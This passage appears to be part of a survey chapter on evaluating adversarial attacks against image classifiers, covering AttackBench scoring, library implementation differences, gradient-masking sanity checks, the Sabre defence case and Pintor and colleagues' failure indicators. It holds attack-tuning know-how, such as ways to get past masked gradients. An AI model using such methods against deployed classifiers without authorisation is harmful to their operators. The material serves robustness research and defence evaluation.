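For comparison, the benchmark builds an imaginary best attack by taking the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. The upper limit ε₀ is the smallest budget at which this best attack leaves 0% robust accuracy, and A* is the area under its curve. The optimality score is

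ξ = (R(0) · ε₀ − A) / (R(0) · ε₀ − A*)

where R(0) is the accuracy on clean images. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known change on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues average the score over the networks and report it as a percentage.

If an attack fools the network on an image with a change of size d, that image adds ε₀ − d to the formula's numerator, or nothing if d is larger than ε₀. The denominator adds up the same quantity for the best attack.

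Suppose the smallest known changes for three images are 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps, so ε₀ is 8. An attack that finds changes of 3 and 5 and fails on the last image gets 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 points. The best attack gets 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so the first attack's score is 80%. If the last image instead needs a change of 80, the same attack gets 77 + 75 + 0 = 152 points out of 78 + 76 + 0 = 154, and its score rises to 99% although it did no better. One very resistant image can therefore push every attack's score towards 100%, which makes small differences in the score hard to interpret.

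The score also depends on which attacks are compared. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks. If following a network's gradients works poorly for all of them, the smallest known change may be much larger than necessary, and an attack can score close to 100% while missing most of the smaller changes that a gradient-free search would find.

### A Carlini-Wagner attack level with FGSM

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the ART library's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored an average of 62.5% and took 2,314 seconds, while FGSM averaged 62.9% and took 7.9 seconds. (The times appear to be for the slowest of the five networks.) The results for individual networks do not match what these averages suggest, which is that the two attacks are equally strong and Carlini-Wagner is almost 300 times slower. The table also includes a version of Carlini-Wagner from another library, AdvLib.

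| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, ART | Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2% | 42.3% | 61.0% |
| Certified defence | 84.1% | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 62.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 51.8% | 57.9% | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 60.3% | 81.1% | 94.9% |
| Average | 62.9% | 62.5% | 63.0% |

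AdvLib's version of Carlini-Wagner has almost the same average score as FGSM, but only because of one network. On the network with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, it found an adversarial example for every image, though the changes were so large that it scored almost nothing. Across the other four networks it averaged 78.6%, against 63.1% for FGSM. On the last network in the table, it scored nearly 14 points higher than ART's version and took 265 seconds, about a ninth of the time. Much of Carlini-Wagner's apparent weakness and slowness therefore comes from ART's code.

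The settings also put Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage. Most implementations allow up to 10,000 steps by default in each run of the search for the constant c. Cinà and colleagues shortened this search to fit the limit of 2,000 passes, or about 1,000 steps in all. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions had used about 200 times as many steps. Some implementations of Carlini-Wagner also compute two gradients when one is enough, so they reach the limit after fewer steps.

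FGSM, on the other hand, benefited from repeated runs at different budgets, which the benchmark used to compare it with attacks that look for the smallest change. For ℓ∞, this search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure. Once an attack succeeds, the search narrows the gap between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked. For an image that needs a budget of 5.6/255, the search would try 1, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 5 (in units of 1/255), and so on, for ten runs. The single-step attack in the table is therefore FGSM combined with a search, and it used about 60 passes per image.

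PGD and APGD receive the same help, but it uses more of their compute. Ten runs share 2,000 passes, or 1,000 steps, so each run gets about 100 steps. That was enough for APGD to compete with attacks designed to find the smallest change. An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget could give all 1,000 steps to a single run, which might change the ranking.

### An older attack ahead of APGD

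On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the basic iterative method, a 2016 forerunner of PGD, scored 98%, while the best untargeted version of APGD scored 97%. Both used almost the whole allowance, so the older attack did not win by using more computation. But the gap is only one point, and Cinà and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The targeted version of APGD scored highest on ImageNet, at 99.2%, and on CIFAR-10 untargeted APGD beat the basic iterative method by 97.5% to 94.6%. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that the older attack is better, though it is a reason not to assume that the newer one always wins.

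Averages can also hide a real failure. AdvLib's version of FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks. On the k-winners-take-all network it scored 0.6%, far below FGSM's 51.8%. This reversal is probably real rather than a fault of the comparison, because the network's many small jumps make its gradients unreliable. FAB's average over all five networks is about 78%, well below its usual score and far above its score on that network.

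### The same attack in different libraries

Some of the largest differences in AttackBench are between versions of the same attack. The table shows scores for untargeted APGD under ℓ∞.

| Version of APGD | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 97.5% | 39.1% |
| AdvLib | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| ART | 77.5% | not listed |
| TorchAttacks, batches of 128 images | 61.3% | not listed |
| TorchAttacks, one image at a time | about 98.5% | not listed |

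ART's version starts from five random points by default, while the original and AdvLib versions start from one. The extra starting points, which normally make an attack stronger, used up the allowance before the search had tried smaller budgets. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored about 26%.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's version and the original differed by almost 58 points under ℓ∞ and almost 60 under ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the choice of loss can matter this much when cross-entropy saturates. On CIFAR-10, the same two versions were within about one point of each other. Three of the four ImageNet networks were also adversarially trained, and cross-entropy and DLR often give similar results on such networks. A test that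 changed only the loss would show how much of the gap it explains.

With batches of 128 images, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, presumably just the network's ordinary error rate. The formula should have given it a score of 0%, but the published score for that network is 66%, higher than FGSM's 56.2%. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, TorchAttacks' APGD was among the best attacks.

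Some implementations that failed on many images may therefore have scored too high. These could include ART's version of Carlini-Wagner, which failed on about 14% of images on average. Its near tie with FGSM is uncertain because the shortened search probably lowered its score, while a scoring error may have raised it.

The basic iterative method is the clearest example of a difference in implementation reversing a ranking. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version averaged about 88% over the five networks and ART's averaged 22.6%, while FGSM averaged 37.9%. Someone using only ART would therefore conclude that one step is better than many.

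Cinà and colleagues ran almost every implementation with its default settings. This suits evaluators who plan to use a library as installed, but it doesn't show how strong an attack can be when tuned. A low score may therefore come from the attack, its code or its defaults.

### Which attacks lead

Despite these reversals, the benchmark supports the usual expectation that optimisation makes attacks stronger. An iterative attack ranked first in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, the single-step attack ranked in the bottom five under every norm for which the benchmark included one.

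| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | Single step on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (number of values changed) | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | not tested |
| ℓ1 (sum of the changes) | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% | 28% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% | 37.9% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% | 62.9% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are iterative attacks that search for small changes. The gap between the leader and the single-step attack is at least 34 points under every norm where both took part, much larger than most of the differences among the leading attacks.

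Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so a very small gradient doesn't lead to very small steps. None of the leading attacks kept its step size fixed throughout the run. The researchers didn't change one feature at a time, so the attacks may have done well for other reasons, such as their carefully written code, which mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original developers.

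No attack scored 100%, so even the highest-scoring attacks missed smaller changes that other attacks found. Cinà and colleagues see this as a reason to combine attacks when testing a defence, which also makes the result less dependent on any one library's code.

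## Tests of whether an attack is really stronger

When a network keeps 60% accuracy under attack, either the network resisted or the attack failed. A few tests help to tell which, by checking the result against something that should hold for any competent attack. For example, giving the attack a larger budget should not raise the network's accuracy. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this kind in 2018, and cautioned that they might not characterise every case of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist a year later.

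### Checks on a single attack

The quickest test is to plot the loss on one input at every step. If the attack maximises the loss, the curve should rise on most steps and then level off. A curve that is flat from the start suggests a zero gradient. One that jumps up and down suggests steps that are too large or a network with random parts, and one that falls suggests a wrong gradient or a sign error. A normal-looking curve is weaker evidence that the attack works than an abnormal one is that it has failed, because the loss also levels off when the search is stuck at a local maximum.

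Next, the evaluator doubles the number of steps. If the attack then breaks more inputs, the first run had not converged. An attack needs more steps when the budget is larger or the steps are smaller. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel needs 8 steps to reach the edge of its range and 16 to cross the range. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with such settings usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they also cite a case that needed a million. Doubling the steps won't reveal a search caught in a loop, so the evaluator should also try other starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well.

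The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports an extreme failure of this test on a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The network's accuracy was 71.0% on clean images, 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255, but 0% under PGD at both budgets. The rising accuracy was therefore a sign that FGSM had failed.

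A plot of accuracy against budget also lets readers compare an attack with known limits. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attack that needs a larger median change than this is missing adversarial examples that are already in the data set.

To test whether the loss ever falls as the budget grows, the evaluator should run the attack separately at each budget. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a small simulated quantum classifier and carried the best attack from each budget over to the larger ones. This is sensible when estimating robustness, since a change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. But it guarantees that the reported loss never falls, so any attack would pass the test. In the separate PGD runs, the loss fell at a larger budget for one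 or two of the ten training seeds in at least four of the five versions of the classifier.

With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack should succeed on every input, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. An attack that doesn't is missing errors that must exist. PGD with cross-entropy failed this test on the ballot classifiers, leaving robust accuracy at 100% at the maximum budget.

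### Comparisons with other attacks

An iterative attack should succeed on at least as many inputs as a single-step one. If it succeeds on fewer, its search may be stuck, or its code may be discarding adversarial examples it has already found.

Gomes tentatively suggests that a very large gap in the expected direction is also a warning, because it means the gradient at the clean image was a poor guide. On one network trained with a single-step attack, FGSM left 57.0% accuracy and PGD left 3.0%. However, an undefended network had a gap of 43 points in the same experiments, so a large gap alone does not indicate masking.

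A gradient-free attack should almost always do worse than a white-box attack that uses gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying one gradient-free attack that uses the network's confidence and one that needs only the final label. A defence that rounds or thresholds its outputs can stop an attack that relies on confidence, even when adversarial examples are easy to find.

A transfer attack should also break fewer inputs than a direct one. The surrogate should be as similar to the target as possible, and the same network without the defence is a good first choice. If the transfer attack breaks more inputs, the defence has probably made the target's gradients unreliable without removing its adversarial examples.

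Random noise is the weakest attack to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred inputs. The search starts far from the original input and looks for smaller changes each time it succeeds. If it finds an error that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack clearly needs work. Finding nothing is less informative, because random search can easily miss rare errors. With 100,000 samples, it has a 95% chance of success only if at least about 0.003% of the allowed changes cause an error. If one in a billion does, even a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

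Finally, the evaluator can run the attack on a model known to be broken. This matters most for new attacks, since it is easy to design one that never works. Carlini and colleagues suggest using either a defence that others have already broken or a model built to be insecure. The evaluator can also remove the parts of a defence meant to provide security and keep the rest. If the attack still fails, the remaining parts are probably interfering with it. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random choices, check that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually.

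The GPT-2 experiment described earlier went further by giving text attacks problems with known solutions. Such planted solutions are hard to make realistic. Even a poor attack will find a planted adversarial example if the loss slopes smoothly towards it, while a good gradient attack will miss one that is an isolated point with no slope around it.

### Counting input by input

Averages can hide failures that a comparison of individual inputs reveals. In this made-up example, a cross marks each input that an attack broke.

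| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| Random search | × | × | × | | | | × | × | | | 50% |
| Either attack | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | 20% |

PGD has the better average, as expected, but it missed adversarial examples for inputs 7 and 8, which random search broke. If random search had broken inputs 1 to 5 instead, its average would have been the same, but there would have been no evidence that PGD had missed anything.

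The robust accuracy to report is the one in the last row:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

where c(a, x) is 1 if the network still classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is over attacks, separately for each of the n inputs. If the evaluator averaged first and then chose the strongest attack, the result would be 40%, although the evaluator already has adversarial examples for eight of the ten inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often very close in practice. When they aren't, the inputs that only the weaker attack broke are the best place to look for the fault.

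The union of all attacks also gives a fairer comparison between defences, because otherwise one defence may look better under a weak attack and the other under a strong one. With a randomised network, every extra attempt adds some lucky successes, so the evaluator should retest each adversarial example on new random draws unless the threat model allows repeated attempts.

RobustBench, the public collection of defended models, automates one of these comparisons. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. A flag based on averages would not catch the problem in the table, where random search did worse overall. Pintor and colleagues also object that gradient-free attacks require a lot of computation and may themselves miss adversarial examples, so the flag can't detect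 every flawed evaluation.

### The Sabre case

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, showed several of these warning signs in its own published results. It filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper in 2024. It claimed that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found these problems in the evaluation:

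- Accuracy was about 92.66% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture solid grey.
- On a speech data set, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.
- In another test, 100 steps of PGD left higher accuracy than FGSM did.
- The evaluation included no gradient-free attack, no random noise and no attack designed for Sabre.

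Carlini had GPT-4 identify the first two from the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, then checked its answers himself.

The cause was one line of code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient when the real one is missing or useless. Sabre's filter was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5% with the original seven steps of PGD and to 0% with 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

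Diallo and Patras then changed the code three times, and Carlini broke each new version with a similarly small change.

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | an imitation of rounding had a backward slope | added BPDA | 79% accuracy on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
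| Third | rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | skipped rounding while computing the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90% to 0% |
| Fourth | following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | reversed the direction of each step | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 4% |

The second version was meant to round pixel values while keeping a usable gradient, but its function returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. The slope was therefore negative almost everywhere, and PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. On MNIST, the second version rounds every pixel to black or white, which makes small changes harder to exploit. Carlini's attack still succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 13% in earlier work that used this kind of rounding alone. The CIFAR-10 result for this version comes from a model that Carlini trained, because Diallo and Patras had not yet released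 theirs.

He does not explain why the fourth version's gradients pointed backwards. The 4% accuracy is well below the 10% that random guessing would give. Diallo and Patras had told him that they left the rounding out of the first release by accident, but they later told him that the fourth version, which had no rounding, matched the original experiments.

In their reply, which Carlini printed in full, Diallo and Patras rejected the comparison between iterative and single-step attacks. They wrote that iterative attacks would do better only if they stopped changing inputs that the network already misclassified, which standard implementations don't do. These implementations can lose an adversarial example they have found, but this is a fault in the attack. The fault also doesn't explain the Sabre results, because the same seven-step attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to less than 5% once Carlini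 removed the BPDA wrapper.

They accepted that accuracy at a budget of 0.5 should be no better than guessing, but added that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the necessary changes. That is true, but it means their attack had missed adversarial examples that must exist. They also considered gradient-free attacks to be outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss.

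### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues tried to automate this kind of diagnosis. They defined six indicators, each of which checks an attack on a single input for one type of failure and points to a fix.

| Indicator | Fires when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | use BPDA for the part responsible |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the input | average over the defence's randomness or over nearby points |
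| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a different, unsuccessful input | return the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total progress came in the last ten steps | use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the surrogate but not the target | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails without a budget | change the loss |

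Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the program draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the input and computes

V = min( (1/100) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

where L₀ is the loss at the input and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th random point. If L₀ is 0.50 and the other losses differ from it by 0.06 on average, V is 12% and the indicator fires. A difference of 0.04 gives 8%, which is below the threshold.

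For incomplete optimisation, the program tracks the best loss found so far, L̂, and computes how much of its total change came at the end of a run of n steps:

D = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁰⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Using the best loss so far prevents a noisy path from looking like progress.

Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds by measuring V and D on nine networks, with ten images each. V averaged 0.41 on the k-winners-take-all network and 1.00 on the one with random input transformations, but at most about 0.03 on the other seven. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. They chose low thresholds because they consider a missed failure much worse than a false alarm. They demonstrated the method on the same nine networks, so the separation is weak evidence of how often the indicators would be wrong on new ones.

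The evaluator first tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random sample, to avoid wasting computation on a full attack with useless gradients. Even one positive result in the sample requires a repair. After the full attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, makes any repairs, and reruns the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and none of these checks finds a problem, the evaluator finally tries it without a budget on a small sample. Designing a new loss, or an attack that includes the whole defence, still takes human judgement.

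Robust accuracy can also be fairly high without any of the indicators being triggered. None was triggered in attacks on a linear detector of Android malware, whose robust accuracy was 58% when the attacker could add five objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. A linear model is easy to attack because its gradient is the same everywhere, so the 58% is probably due to the five-object limit rather than a failed search.

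### Alarms on six published defences

Pintor and colleagues also used APGD, with cross-entropy and with DLR, to test six recent defences that they had not chosen for known evaluation errors. None of the first five indicators fired on any of these defences, but the indicator for unconstrained attack failure fired on all six. The next table shows how many of ten unbounded attacks failed, and the lower of the robust accuracies measured with the two losses at 8/255. For three of the defences, Gomes had tested what appear to be the same networks using PGD without a budget.

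| Defence | Failures, cross-entropy | Failures, DLR | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy under Gomes's unbounded PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90% | not tested |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 55% | 0% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 57% | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 59% | 0% |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 47% | not tested |
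| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 64% | not tested |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable and suggest attacks adapted to each defence. The test flags a problem if even one attack in a sample of ten fails. Between two and ten attacks failed in every sample here, so a slightly stricter rule would have given almost the same result. The rule could matter more in other evaluations, because an unbounded attack that failed on only 5% of images would still fail at least once in about 40% of samples of ten.

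Gomes's results suggest that the problem lay in APGD's unbounded runs rather than in the networks. With no limit on the perturbation, ordinary PGD fooled all three networks on every image in 25 steps, so their gradients did lead to errors. Pintor and colleagues' own control supports this, as their unbounded PGD attack never failed on another adversarially trained network.

A possible reason is APGD's long first step, which may also have weakened the attack on one of the ballot classifiers. If the perturbation budget covers the whole brightness range, that step can turn every pixel black or white, and the search then continues from a picture unlike any the network was trained on. No one has tested this explanation on the six defences.

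The results at 8/255 may be accurate even if the unbounded attacks failed. In Gomes's tests, AutoAttack, which adds a gradient-free attack, left the same three networks with between 54.5% and 57.0% robust accuracy. This is close to what Pintor and colleagues measured with APGD alone, given that they used only 100 images. For these three defences, the indicator seems to have detected a real failure of the unbounded attack, but one that had little effect on the reported robustness.

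The defence by Stutz and colleagues is more suspicious because all 20 unbounded attacks failed and its robust accuracy was 26 points above the next highest in the table. Here the failed attacks are a good reason to distrust the 90% figure. The defences by Ding and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues have failure rates similar to those of the first three, but without another unbounded attack it is unclear whether the same explanation applies.

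### Proofs as a check from the other side

All the tests so far check for faults in an attack, and an attack can give only an upper bound on robustness. For some networks, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound by showing that a particular input has no adversarial example within the budget.

Suppose a proof certifies 30 of 100 test inputs as robust and the attacks leave 38 correctly classified. True robust accuracy is between 30% and 38%, so a better attack could break at most eight more inputs. If an attack breaks one of the 30 certified inputs, either the proof or its code is wrong, or the attack has exceeded its budget. This error might be visible only when individual inputs are compared, because accuracy under the attack could still be above 30%.

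The gap between the bounds is usually much larger. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proof methods worked only for networks designed with them in mind, and that checking even modestly sized ordinary networks often took too much computation. They estimated that the best defences without proofs were often far more robust than the certified ones. A low certified accuracy therefore doesn't show that the attacks missed anything, since the proof method may be weak. A proof also covers only the inputs that were checked.

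### When a weak model passes

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

Feature Scatter, one of the defences in Gomes's comparison, passed most of the tests even though its measured robustness was far too high. At 8/255, accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under the gradient-free attack SPSA. PGD beat the single-step attack and came within half a percentage point of the gradient-free one. It also did better with a larger budget, and succeeded on every image with an unlimited budget. However, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%.

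SPSA's half-point lead over PGD is too small to count as a warning. Judging by the figures, the samples were about 100 and 200 images, and chance differences of several points are normal at those sizes. A better clue was that doubling PGD's perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy on Feature Scatter by only 6 points, compared with 26 on Carmon and colleagues' network. Checking only whether the success rate increased would have missed this.

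A gradient-free attack is also a poor test of a network with random parts. Boytsov and colleagues showed this with a model that chose randomly among three ordinary networks. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common type on which existing gradient-free attacks fail.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier from simulated oscillators that influence one another and start in a random state. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack's version for randomised models. Habibi and colleagues call this the expected ordering when gradients are informative, and the opposite ordering a "canonical signature of gradient masking". They are right about the opposite ordering, but Square Attack may do worse on a randomised network because of the randomness,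 so the ordering they found is weak evidence that the gradients are informative.

Their other results give more reason for doubt:

| Attack on the oscillator network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

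The transfer attack beat AutoAttack by about 6 points without using the network's gradients. The AutoAttack figure is an average over five trained networks with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further. The 70.59% accuracy they measured under the transfer attack is a better upper bound than the 76.63% they report as their main result, and accuracy could be lower still if an input had to withstand every attack to count as correct.

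PGD was still improving slightly when Habibi and colleagues doubled its steps from 50 to 100. The steady fall in accuracy is consistent with informative gradients, as they say, but it also means that the attack may not have fully converged. The last doubling lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, so extra steps alone would probably not close the gap to the transfer attack.

The quantum classifier of Friedewald and colleagues passed all 50 of its checks for gradient masking. Each check used only one example and had four conditions. The reported results could not break one of these conditions, the rule about larger budgets. Friedewald and colleagues say they do not treat the passes as evidence of worst-case robustness.

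Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish weak networks from strong ones. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

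That comparison pairs losses that Durgule recorded at a budget of 0.1 with accuracies for a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the networks had similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses. The result is better evidence that a loss curve at one budget doesn't predict robustness at a larger one.

Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient directions of successive steps. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 on the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 on the network trained with the larger one, which was slightly more robust at 0.1 and much more robust at 0.2. Gradients can therefore be unsteady without a defence masking them. Durgule reports that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly. Unlike the loss, this number directly shows whether the attack changed the label, though it also depends on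 the attack's step size and starting point.
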